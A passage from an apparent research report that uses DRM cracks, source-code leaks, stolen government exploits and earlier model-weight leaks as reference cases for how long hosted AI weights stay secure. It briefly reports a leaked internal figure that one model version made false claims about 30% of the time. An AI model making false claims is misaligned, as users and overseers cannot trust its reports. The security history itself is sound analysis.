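The loss from a crack in week twelve would then be about 1%, which agrees with Volckmann's result. An L under four weeks is closer to what Felten's reader suggested for films than to Felten's guess of months.

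A lock that holds for twelve weeks is therefore worth almost as much to a publisher as one that is never broken. Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after twelve weeks at very little cost, and might win back customers who dislike it. TechSpot reported that some large publishers already did so. So Denuvo could be a commercial success even if hackers cracked every game within a year.

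If an AI developer keeps a model on its own servers to prevent cyberattacks, however, a theft in the twelfth week is no less dangerous than one in the first, unless defenders have used the time to fix their systems or similar models have become available elsewhere.

### One method for every game

At the end of 2025, hackers found a way around Denuvo that did not require them to reverse-engineer each game. They wrote a hypervisor for Windows computers, which runs beneath the operating system as the console makers' hypervisors do, but under the attacker's control. When Denuvo requests information from the processor, the hypervisor intercepts the request and returns the expected answer. The attacker does not have to change any of the game's files, including Denuvo.

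The method produced results within months, and a group called DenuvOwO released most of the bypasses. TechSpot reported that the protection on *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert*, two major releases of early 2026, had lasted only hours. In April a bypass for Capcom's *Pragmata* appeared two days before the game's official release, according to PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow*. By then CrackWatch, an online forum that keeps a list of protected games, counted every Denuvo game except virtual reality games as cracked or bypassed in some form, including some that had been listed as uncracked for years.

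To install the bypass, users had to turn off a Windows feature that blocks unapproved drivers. Early versions also required them to disable Secure Boot, which protects a computer while it starts. Installing it gave a stranger's program control over the whole machine. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) notes that some players would not accept this and waited for a conventional crack.

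Players unwilling to risk the bypass did not always have to wait long for a conventional crack. DSOGaming reported that an anonymous hacker known as voices38 released one for *Resident Evil Requiem* about six weeks after the game came out. By Volckmann's figures, a crack at that point would cost about 5% of revenue, compared with 20% for a crack in the first week. Denuvo may still have protected sales to players who avoided the bypass for a good part of the launch period, so "bypassed within hours" somewhat overstates what publishers lost. Nobody has yet published a study like Volckmann's of sales in 2026.

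Conventional cracking also sped up. Notebookcheck reported that the hacker voices38 released cracks for five games, including *Star Wars Outlaws* and *Mortal Kombat 1*, in about 24 hours on 5 and 6 September 2026, while a second hacker cracked *Far Cry 5*.

### Online checks and a lawsuit

Irdeto announced at the end of March that it was working on new versions of Denuvo for the affected games. It promised that these would not slow the games down and would not themselves run beneath Windows. Early signs suggested that a changed version could help a little, as DenuvOwO needed days to bypass the protection on *Mega Man Star Force Legacy Collection*, compared with hours for other games. According to TweakTown's *Hypervisor-based bypasses defeat Denuvo with day-zero cracks*, Irdeto's likely goal was to get back to delays of weeks or months.

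Copy protection could detect the hypervisor, for example by timing the processor, because an intercepted request takes slightly longer to answer. It could also make the game contact a server more often to renew its licence. HotHardware repeated a claim by an X account that the publisher 2K and Denuvo might require some games to go online every 14 days, and FitGirl, a well-known distributor of pirated games, suggested that the checks could become daily. More frequent checks would inconvenience paying customers, who might lose access to a game if the server shut down.

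More frequent checks would probably not be enough, because the program that asks the server for permission still runs on the attacker's computer, where the attacker can alter it or feed it a false reply. Keeping part of the game on the server gives stronger protection, because a copied file is then incomplete. The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game* expected some publishers to move further towards games that work only online. Others might accept more piracy on the first day or stop paying for Denuvo. According to PlayGround.ru's *Irdeto теряет клиентов*, 2K's *NBA 2K27* apparently came out without Denuvo, the first game in the series to do so for several years.

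On 14 September 2026, Denuvo also sued voices38 in California for bypassing its protection on 26 games, from *FIFA 20* to *Pragmata*. Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo does not own the games, so it could not sue for copyright infringement and relied instead on the DMCA's ban on circumventing digital locks.

The lawsuit's clearest effect was on DenuvOwO, a group it did not name. The group disbanded in late September, after bypassing the protection on more than 60 games, and TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member cited the legal risk. Its method may have survived. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) mentions a forum user's suspicion that every one of the group's releases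 contained the source code, which would make it fairly easy for others to continue its work.

The hacker Denuvo did sue, voices38, carried on, cracking *Atomfall* in October and *Phantom Blade Zero* in November. A court let the company demand account details from Discord, Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam, but by November none had supplied a name or an address. Discord's record showed only a deleted user, Reddit objected to the request, and Valve's data pointed to several countries. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Denuvo then asked for another 90 days.

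### When many locks fail together

Before 2026, a publisher could reasonably estimate the risk to a new game from more than eleven years of Denuvo games. Hackers cracked some in days and others after months or years, with no obvious pattern. That record was a fair guide as long as hackers had to crack each game separately, but it contained almost no information about the chance that somebody would find a method that worked on all of them.

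Suppose fifty products each have a one-in-ten chance of losing their protection in a given year. If their locks are unrelated, the chance that all fifty fail in the same year is 0.1 to the fiftieth power, which is effectively zero. If they all use one lock and a single method opens it everywhere, the chance is one in ten. Both cases average five failures a year, but products that share a lock typically go years without trouble and then all fail at once, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that they are safe.

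Hosted AI models have more varied defences than games protected by Denuvo, because each developer builds much of its own security. But developers buy chips from the same few makers and rent computers from the same few cloud companies. A serious flaw in something they share could expose the weights of several models in the same month. If five developers have each kept their weights private for three years, their combined fifteen years are weaker evidence of security than fifteen independent years would be, to the extent that they rely on the same equipment.

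## How often does code that companies keep to themselves leak?

People who bought a locked disc or console could try to break the lock at home. Source code is harder to get because the company never sells it. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler usually turns it into instructions for the computer. A customer who buys the program gets only those instructions, which take a very long time to decipher, and a customer who uses it as an online service gets neither the instructions nor the source code.

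This makes source code a closer match for model weights than a film disc is. The table lists seven well-known leaks. In the first four, companies sold or distributed a program but kept its source code private. In the last three, the software ran only on the owner's servers.

| What leaked | Made public | Age of the secret | Route | Could outsiders run a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Half-Life 2* | October 2003 | about 4 years in development | intruder | yes, unfinished |
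| Windows 2000 and NT 4.0 | February 2004 | 4 and 7½ years | a partner's computer | no |
| Windows XP and Server 2003 | September 2020 | 19 and 17 years | unknown | Server 2003 yes, XP only in part |
| Claude Code | March 2026 | 13 months | packaging mistake | yes, but without the AI model |
| Twitch | October 2021 | 10 years | configuration mistake, then an intruder | no known copy |
| Yandex | January 2023 | 25 years | former employee, according to Yandex | no |
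| Google Search documentation | spring 2024 | 25 years | automated publishing mistake | no, it contained no code |

The ages are counted from the product's launch, except for *Half-Life 2*. They only roughly measure how old the leaked code was, because programmers often rewrite code. Some of the code that leaked from Twitch ten years after its launch was probably only weeks old.

### Programs sold without their source code

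In September 2003, the month the games company Valve planned to release *Half-Life 2*, a German fan named Axel Gembe attacked its network and eventually stole the game's source code. According to Kotaku Australia, Gembe also took enough artwork and other files for people to build a working version of the unfinished game. According to Combine OverWiki's *Half-Life 2 leak*, the code leaked on 2 October and the playable version on 7 October. Another set of Valve's development files for the game leaked in 2023, and a more complete set came out later.

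On 12 February 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the source code for Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 were circulating online. Microsoft (2004) denied that its own network had been breached. Mook (2004), in *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft*, traced the Windows 2000 files to a computer at Mainsoft, a partner licensed to use Windows code in its own products. The files were dated 25 July 2000, so someone could have copied them at any time in the three and a half years before they surfaced.

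Many other organisations could also see the code. *What the Windows Source Code Leak Means to You* (Thurrott, 2004) explains that Microsoft had opened it to governments, companies and universities that signed secrecy agreements, partly to reassure them that it contained no back doors. The leak was unrelated to that programme, but each organisation that held the code was another place it could leak from. Estimates of the share that leaked ranged from 1% to 15%, too little to build a working copy of Windows. The leaked code may still have helped an attacker. Four days later, Microsoft was investigating a flaw in Internet Explorer that someone had allegedly found by reading the code, though the latest version of the browser already had a fix.

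In the far larger 2020 leak, a user called billgates3 posted 43 gigabytes of Microsoft files on the message board 4chan, including source code for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Paganini (2020) reports in *Developer successfully compiled leaked source code for MS Windows XP* that an outside developer built Server 2003 from the leaked code without difficulty, but that the XP code lacked at least one critical file, the program that handles logging in. The poster claimed that hackers had been passing Microsoft's code around for years. If that is true, the first theft happened earlier, on a date nobody has published, and the 19 years in the table measure how long the public took to find out.

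### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is an Anthropic product that writes and edits software. The customer's computer runs a program called a harness, which gives the AI model its tools and instructions and restricts what it may do. The model stays on Anthropic's servers. VentureBeat (2026) put the product's annualized revenue at $2.5 billion.

Anthropic distributed the Claude Code harness through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. Companies usually scramble such code before publishing it, so that it still runs but is hard to read. Their engineers debug it with a source map, a file that links the scrambled code to the original. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included a 59.8-megabyte source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the source map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's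 cloud storage that held the harness's complete source code, about 500,000 lines in nearly 2,000 files.

Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, posted a link to download the code on the social network X. Within hours, thousands of developers were studying it, and many were copying it to GitHub, a website for sharing software. *Inside Claude Code* reports that users made more than 40,000 forks, or linked copies, before Anthropic had the code removed.

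Anthropic blamed the leak of its AI coding tool's source code on human error in packaging and said it exposed no customer data or passwords. Roy Paz, a security researcher, thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks. Anthropic denied this, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026), and if the company is right, its normal checks failed to stop the file from being released.

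An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, the month Anthropic launched the tool. Days before the March leak, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

The package contained the harness's source code but not the weights of any Claude model. Outsiders learned about unreleased features, such as an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle, and saw internal test results. One version of a model codenamed Capybara made false claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Outsiders could build and modify the harness, but it does nothing useful without a model, and Anthropic could still refuse requests to its own models.

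In that sense hosting worked, because only the part of the product that customers had on their machines leaked. But publishing an update to the harness presumably never involves the weights, so this mistake could hardly have released them. The leak is therefore weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights, although it shows that a company with strong reasons to be careful can make the same publishing error twice in 13 months.

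### Software that ran only on the owner's servers

Twitch, a live video website owned by Amazon, had almost everything leaked at once. On 6 October 2021 an anonymous person posted about 125 gigabytes of its data on 4chan. GitGuardian, a company that searches code for exposed passwords, counted 6,000 internal code repositories and three million documents in the leak. Twitch (2021) said that an error in a server configuration change had exposed the data, which an outsider then accessed. Platformer's *A catastrophe at Twitch* quotes former engineers who said that every engineer could copy every repository. Anyone who got into one engineer's account could therefore have taken the entire code base.

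The Twitch archive was about 15% of the size of Llama 3.1 405B's weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes in the two-byte format Meta released. Twitch's defences evidently did not stop a transfer as large as the archive. Yet nobody has publicly launched a copy of Twitch from it. A competitor would still have needed servers to carry the video, and streamers and viewers to make the site worth visiting.

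In late January 2023, someone posted 44.7 gigabytes of source code from the Russian internet company Yandex on a hackers' forum. The code came from its search engine, maps, email, taxi service and other products. Yandex denied being hacked and blamed a former employee, according to TechRadar's *Yandex denies it was hacked, says rogue employee to blame for breach*. Candid.Technology reports that, with a few exceptions, the files included neither ready-to-run programs nor trained machine-learning models, so outsiders could learn much about how Yandex's services worked but could not run them. Yandex may have guarded its models better than its code, or it may equally have stored them in a different system that the thief never looked at.

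The leaked files were dated 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. McCrea, a privacy engineer, noted that if someone copied the files that day, that person kept them for 11 months. The person who posted the files claimed to have taken them in July. Even if that is true, the public did not know about the theft for about six months.

Google's leak exposed documentation for its search software, but not the software itself. An automated tool published to GitHub more than 2,500 pages of internal documents from Google's search division. SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024) counted 14,014 attributes, which are kinds of data that Google can record about web pages and their visitors. The documents did not show how much each attribute affects a page's position in the results, or whether Google uses it for ranking at all.

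SparkToro dates the upload to 27 March 2024, while CXOToday's *Google Confirms Rankings Doc Leak* gives 13 March. Google removed the pages on 7 May, so they were public for six to eight weeks. Rappler reported that Google confirmed on 29 May that the pages were real but warned against drawing conclusions from incomplete information.

Of the seven leaks, only the theft from Valve clearly required a skilled attack from outside. Mistakes by the owners caused or enabled at least three. A developer of hosted AI could likewise have excellent defences against intruders and still publish a sensitive file by accident, or give too many employees access to it.

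### Trying to take a leak back

After the Claude Code leak, Anthropic used the DMCA, which also lets copyright holders demand that a website remove unauthorized copies. GitHub records which copy came from which, so it can disable a whole family of forks at once. It had already done this for Anthropic in March 2025, when the family had 15 repositories (GitHub, 2025). In 2026 it disabled more than 8,100, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and some developers complained that their projects had disappeared despite containing none of the leaked code.

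This removed many copies from one website, but not those on people's own computers. One programmer also used AI tools to recreate Claude Code's functions in other programming languages, so that the information would stay available without the risk of a takedown. Slashdot reports that the rewritten version became popular on GitHub too. Someone with stolen weights could do something similar by training the model a little further, which would change the numbers in the file so that a search for exact copies would miss it.

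Google also tried and failed to undo its mistake, as TechSpot noted. Its tool had attached an open-source licence to the documents, which lets anyone copy and reuse them. In 2004 Microsoft sent letters to people who had downloaded the Windows code, and showed warnings to users who searched for it on file-sharing networks. The code was still circulating 22 years later, when Suiche gave a copy to an AI agent to study (*From Y2K to Patch Tuesday 2025*, 2026).

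Removing only some copies of leaked code can be enough to protect a business, because few established competitors would openly use stolen code, and old code becomes less useful as the live product changes. Yandex (2023) said the published fragments were already out of date and that it had never used some of them. Takedowns do much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal needs only one surviving copy.

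Leaked weights are also closer to a finished product than most of these leaks were. With hardware and a fairly short program that sets out the steps of the calculation, a thief can run the model without the training data, the developer's customers or the rest of its software. No working copy of Yandex or Twitch appeared after those thefts, but that is weak evidence that stolen weights would also go unused.

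### Rebuilding a server without its code

Fans of online games have built working substitutes for companies' servers without leaked code. In a typical online game, the player's computer holds the pictures, sounds and maps, while the company's server tracks where everyone is and decides what happens. Players can record the messages that the two exchange, even if the messages are encrypted, because the game has to decrypt them on the player's computer.

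For example, when a player hits a monster, the recording contains the game's message identifying the target and the server's reply with the damage done. By recording many fights with different weapons and opponents, fans can work out the format of the messages and estimate how the server calculates damage. They then write a server that gives suitable replies and change a setting in the game so that it connects to their server instead of the official one.

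In the late 1990s, volunteers built a substitute for Battle.net, the service through which Blizzard's customers played its games online. They developed the substitute, called bnetd, partly by logging traffic between the games and Blizzard's servers. Blizzard sued, and a US appeals court ruled in its favour in 2005. Fans later built servers for Blizzard's *World of Warcraft*, which came out in 2004. One of these, Nostalrius, reported about 150,000 active players when it closed under legal pressure in 2016.

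Better security around the original code would not have stopped the fans. They were reading messages that the company had sent to its own customers, so there was no break-in to detect. Blizzard's *World of Warcraft* server code has no known public leak after 22 years, so for theft it is a censored case, meaning that it could still leak later. But within a few years, Blizzard had lost exclusive control over where people could play the game.

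This method loses some accuracy because fans have to guess at anything the server doesn't reveal, such as the exact odds of finding a rare item, and at what happens in situations that nobody recorded. The company can also change the messages in an update, though fans can keep using an old version of the game, as Nostalrius did.

Distillation starts from the answers a host sends to its users, as fans did when they rebuilt game servers. But a games company has already put much of its product on the player's computer, and fans can write many of the missing rules by hand. A chat application contains almost nothing of the model behind it. Reproducing a hosted model is therefore probably harder than the history of game servers suggests, although that history does show that a company can lose exclusivity even if its file never leaks.

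### What lists of leaks leave out

The table includes only companies that had a leak, so it can't show how common leaks are. Companies whose code stayed private must be far more numerous. Leaks would be fairly common if these seven came from 50 comparable companies over two decades, but rare if they came from 5,000. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of leaked programs, let alone of the companies that could have leaked one.

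No available count measures how often companies' private code leaks. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found 28.65 million new passwords, access keys and similar credentials in public code on GitHub, but leaving a password in public code is different from leaking a whole program. The report also found that internal repositories were six times as likely as public ones to contain such credentials, so leaked source code can help an attacker enter other systems. GitHub's archive of takedown notices might support a better count, though it would include only leaks that reached GitHub and whose owners complained.

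Some hosted software has run for decades without a known public leak. Google has run its search engine since 1998, and the code that ranks its results is not known to have leaked publicly. However, Google disclosed in January 2010 that attackers operating from China had stolen some of its intellectual property, which they never released to the public.

Lists of famous leaks miss thefts that neither the thief nor the victim makes public. The person who posted Twitch's code wanted to embarrass the company and help its competitors, which required publicity. A government or competitor that steals code usually has good reason to keep the theft secret. An earlier theft from Yandex became public in 2015 only because a court convicted an employee who had copied the search engine's code and tried to sell it.

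Server-only software can leak in a form that outsiders can run, and a sizeable community can use it for years before the public hears of it. The publisher NCSoft closed the online game *City of Heroes* in 2012. In 2019, former players learned that a small group had been running a private server with the game's original code for about six years.

Leaks look more common than they are if we leave out companies whose code never leaked, and rarer if we leave out secret thefts. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. An estimate of the yearly leak rate has to account for the companies that never leaked, and even then it covers only the leaks that became public.

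The leaks are also unevenly spread across companies. Microsoft, Valve, Yandex and Anthropic each lost code or development files more than once. Some companies may be more careless than others, or give more people access to their code. Famous companies also attract more thieves and more people who check each new release for mistakes, as Shou did with Claude Code. An average across all software companies would therefore understate the risk to the leading AI developers, whose files are among the most valuable to steal.

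## What happened to hacking tools meant for a few trusted users?

Intelligence agencies write programs for breaking into computers and phones, and buy others from contractors. Many of these programs contain exploits, code that takes advantage of a mistake in somebody else's software. The owners keep exploits secret because each one works only until the software's maker fixes the mistake, and because anyone who obtained the code could use it too. An AI developer that withholds a model with strong hacking skills has a similar worry. Exploits also attract well-funded thieves, as the weights of a leading model would, so the history of exploits may be a better guide than that of ordinary source code.

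### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

In August 2016 an anonymous group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools stolen from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. The US government has never publicly explained how the group got them. Outsiders soon improved on the published tools. De Tomas Colatin's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* mentions one for attacking Cisco's network equipment that somebody modified to work against newer versions of Cisco's software.

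The most damaging release came on 14 April 2017, when the Shadow Brokers published tools including EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA had used for five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* The agency reportedly warned Microsoft about the theft, but not the public. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March, a month before the leak, but many people did not install it. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that one of the leaked tools infected more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries before the best-known attack began.

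That attack was WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer, encrypting files and demanding payment to unlock them. It started on 12 May, 28 days after the leak, and had reached at least 150 countries by 15 May (Fortune, 2017). A later attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue. Packt's *Pandora's box busts open* puts the losses from the two attacks in the billions of dollars.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for "stockpiling" software flaws that they often could not keep secret. But when WannaCry appeared on 12 May, Microsoft's fix had been available for almost two months, and it stopped EternalBlue on every version of Windows the company still supported. People with older versions had to wait until 13 May for a fix. The NSA's warning probably prevented a good deal of harm, since without it nobody would have had a fix when the exploit came out.

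Warning software makers would help less after a theft of model weights. EternalBlue was useless against any computer with Microsoft's update, because it relied on one flaw that the update fixed. A model that can find new flaws would still be dangerous after software makers had fixed every flaw it had already found.

### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, began releasing files about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The source was Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software developer who had worked on such tools. The US Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes how he took the files.

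In March 2016 the CIA moved Schulte to another branch after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his administrator privileges to give himself access to a project he no longer worked on. His managers noticed, warned him, and ordered the transfer of administrator privileges from the developers to another division. But Schulte had secretly left an administrator session open on one of the servers. On 20 April, after his colleagues had left, he used it to restore his privileges, copy the backups of the development archives, and delete hundreds of log files. He then sent the copied backups to WikiLeaks from home.

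The CIA learned of the theft ten and a half months later, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the files. Even then the agency could not tell how much Schulte had taken, and its *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) gives a range of 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. The network complied with the CIA's rules at the time, even though it did not monitor what users did, users shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive tools were open to people who did not need them, and nothing effectively stopped anyone from copying files to a portable drive.

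The CIA task force conceded that if Schulte had given the files to a foreign state instead of a publisher, "we might still be unaware of the loss". *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, published by Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2020, made this public after prosecutors had used part of the task force's report as evidence in court.

By October 2017 WikiLeaks had published mostly user guides and other documents, with limited source code, so criminals had less to work with than after the Shadow Brokers' releases. The leak still cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the US Department of Justice. In February 2024 a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for offenses that included the leak and possession of child sexual abuse material.

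### Hacking Team

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold spyware to police forces and governments. On 5 July 2015 an unknown hacker posted about 400 gigabytes of its data online, including emails, invoices and the source code of its products, as IBTimes UK reported. The company's spokesman warned that terrorists and extortionists could now use its technology "if they have the technical ability to do so", according to *Hacking Team claims terrorists can now use its tools* (Dissent, 2015). Trend Micro's *Hackers-for-Hire Hacked, Exploit Kits Get Updated with Leaked Zero-Day* describes how criminals added one of the leaked exploits to kits they used for their own attacks.

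The leak also showed how broadly the company defined a trusted user. A customer list in the files included the FBI and agencies in Poland, Hungary and Cyprus, as well as security services in Sudan, Ethiopia, Bahrain, Uzbekistan and Russia, according to OCCRP's *Online Surveillance Firm ‘Hacking Team’ Gets Hacked*. Any of these customers could have misused or lost the spyware, but the source code leaked from the company itself.

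### The executive who sold exploits

Trenchant, a division of the US defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the US government and close allies. Between April 2022 and June 2025, Peter Williams, an Australian senior employee, sold eight of its products to a Russian broker, Operation Zero. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* gives the fullest account. Williams used the name John Taylor and signed a separate contract for each product. The first was worth about $240,000, and the broker promised him more than $4 million in total.

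Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, which should have protected it from outside hackers, but Williams had legitimate access. Without triggering a security alert, he copied the code to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, moved it to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or Trenchant, and sent it to the buyer.

In October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, Trenchant learned that a foreign broker had one of its tools. It opened an internal inquiry and had Williams, who became general manager that month, oversee it. The inquiry found no break-in, and the company fired one of Williams's subordinates, who denies stealing anything. Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract even though he knew that the FBI was investigating the theft and wanted to speak to him.

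He pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison in February 2026. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million, but in May the court ordered him to pay the company $10 million, on top of an earlier $1.3 million.

Williams's lawyer argued that he had sold only the products he thought least likely to cause harm, Zero Day reported. But Williams could not control who used them next. Operation Zero resold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to a US Treasury statement that MeriTalk quoted. Williams noticed that a broker in South Korea was using code he had sold to the Russians, and then sold the Russians at least one more tool.

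### iPhone exploits in criminal hands

Coruna, a kit of 23 exploits for breaking into iPhones, passed through at least three groups of users within a year, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026). In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same exploits on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put the whole kit on fake finance websites, where it stole cryptocurrency from visitors. The security company iVerify called this the first observed mass attack on iPhones, according to The Hacker News (2026).

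Coruna probably began as a tool for Western governments. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an expert who thought it had cost millions of dollars to develop and resembled other tools attributed to the US government. *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reports that two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of it. The court records don't show whether Williams sold Coruna, because they don't identify the products he stole. Google could not tell how it changed hands but suspected a market in second-hand exploits.

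Coruna was already ageing when criminals got it. It worked only on iPhone software released up to December 2023, and in January 2024 Apple fixed one of the most important flaws the kit exploited, more than a year before Google first saw it. People with up-to-date phones were safe from it, but enough people had older software to make the kit worth using, just as enough people had unpatched copies of Windows in 2017.

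Using an exploit can also expose it, because the attacker has to send the code to the victim's device, where a researcher or a rival may capture it. Google recovered parts of Coruna this way in February 2025, and the rest after the criminals carelessly released a version that still contained its developers' internal names.

Two weeks after the Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described another set of iPhone exploits used by several groups. Since November 2025, surveillance companies and suspected state groups had used DarkSword against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One of these users was the Russian group that had used Coruna. DarkSword may have spread through ordinary sales rather than theft, but that would not have made it easier for its developers to recall.

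### Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool

Cobalt Strike is a legal product, first developed in 2012, that security testers use to imitate an attack on a client's network. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, but they receive a copy to run on their own machines, so its protection can be broken like that of a film or game. Criminals obtained older versions, removed the licence checks and traded the cracked copies on illegal marketplaces.

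In 2021 attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service and took over more than 80% of its computer systems before demanding a ransom. Microsoft estimated that criminals had used such copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

Fortra could not remove the copies from criminals' computers, but it could go after the servers they used to control infected machines. In 2023 it began a joint legal and technical campaign with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share threat information. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* called the campaign broader and more complex than the company's earlier operations, which had each targeted one family of malicious software. Police joined in June 2024, when an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to hosting companies,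 which shut down 593 of them within a week. The campaign also closed more than 200 malicious domains, according to ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow*.

By March 2025, the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) adds that attackers' servers in the United States now last less than a week before a hosting company removes them.

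The 80% figure comes from Fortra, which has an interest in showing success, and it covers only the copies that investigators could see. Criminals who hid their servers better or switched to a different tool would also have lowered the number of visible copies. Even so, this is the best result that any owner of escaped software in this history has measured, though it came more than a decade after the product's release and required help from Microsoft and several police forces.

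The same approach might work against someone who rented out a stolen AI model over the internet, because investigators could look for the server that customers connect to. Investigators would have much less to find if a group ran the model on its own hardware for its own use.

### Tools that stayed secret

Some valuable tools have stayed private for a long time. If the NSA did use EternalBlue for five years, it kept the exploit out of public view for that long even though using it against real targets risked exposing it. The NSA may have had sole possession for less than five years, because nobody has published the date of the theft.

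The CIA may also not have lost everything. The network that Schulte stole from held a folder called Gold, with the final versions of all the tools developed there and their source code. The CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. Gold was better protected than the rest of the network and, at several terabytes, harder to take. WikiLeaks had also published older versions of tools when the newer ones in Gold would have been easier to use. Prosecutors later said that Schulte had copied the "entire" development archives, so the CIA's judgment may be wrong. If it is right, stronger protection for the most important files worked even against an insider on a badly run network.

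Size would protect a model's weights less than it protected Gold. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, which is well within the range of what Schulte may have taken and fits on a single portable drive.

Many other government tools must never have escaped, but outsiders cannot count them. Secret thefts are also a bigger problem here than with company source code, because the agency that loses a tool also has good reason to keep quiet.

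### What hosting would have changed

A customer who buys an exploit or a copy of Cobalt Strike has to receive the code. Hosting an AI model removes this step, as it did when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Hosting would have helped only where a tool escaped through the people using it:

| Tools | How they escaped | Would hosting have prevented it? |
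|---|---|---|
| NSA tools | never publicly explained | unknown |
| CIA tools | an employee copied the archives | no |
| Hacking Team's spyware | a hacker took the company's files | no |
| Trenchant's exploits | a senior employee copied and sold them | no |
| Coruna | unknown | yes, if a customer passed it on |
| Cobalt Strike | criminals cracked copies of the product | yes |

In all three cases marked "no", the thief took files from the owner's own systems. Two of the thieves, Schulte at the CIA and Williams at Trenchant, were employees, so they did not have to get past the defences against outsiders. The CIA had already caught Schulte abusing his powers, and Trenchant knew that a tool was missing. Despite these warnings, neither employer identified the thief in time, and Trenchant suspected the wrong person.

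After Vault 7, the CIA's task force recommended dividing up hacking tools and the people who work on them, so that each employee could reach only what the job required. This limits how much one insider can take. It works less well for an AI model, because the weights are useful only as a complete set, and the machines that answer customers must hold all of them. Williams stole repeatedly over three years to sell eight products, while someone who copied a model's weights once would have all of its capabilities.

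A host also cannot take back an exploit once the model has written it for an approved user. The exploit is then an ordinary file on the user's computer, and others can steal it, buy it or capture it in use, as Google captured Coruna.

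## Have model weights been leaked or stolen?

Three sets of model weights are publicly known to have leaked or been stolen: NovelAI's in 2022, Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024. In October 2026, intruders gained access to model weights belonging to some customers of Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. Only NovelAI had kept its model to itself. Meta and Mistral had already given copies to outsiders, and Fireworks' customers had put theirs on another company's machines.

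| Model | First offered | Weights escaped | Time to failure | Who lost the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image generator | 3 October 2022 | 6 October 2022 | 3 days | the developer |
| Meta's LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 3 March 2023 | 7 days | presumably an approved researcher |
| Mistral's 70-billion-weight model | autumn 2023 | late January 2024 | 4 months at most | a customer's employee |
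| Models of Fireworks' customers | unknown | October 2026 | unknown | the hosting company |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear in the table, because no leak of the weights of their hosted models has become public.

### A startup loses its own model

NovelAI is a small company that sells subscriptions to AI tools for writing stories and making pictures. It built its image generator by further training Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model, on anime-style art. Customers could type a description on the company's website and receive a picture, but they could not download the weights.

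NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder got into the company's GitHub account and other places where it stored code, and the files were soon spreading on file-sharing networks. NovelAI confirmed the breach and acknowledged that the leak contained its proprietary software and source code. The model weights leaked too, and people who ran them at home with the website's settings got almost the same pictures as the website produced.

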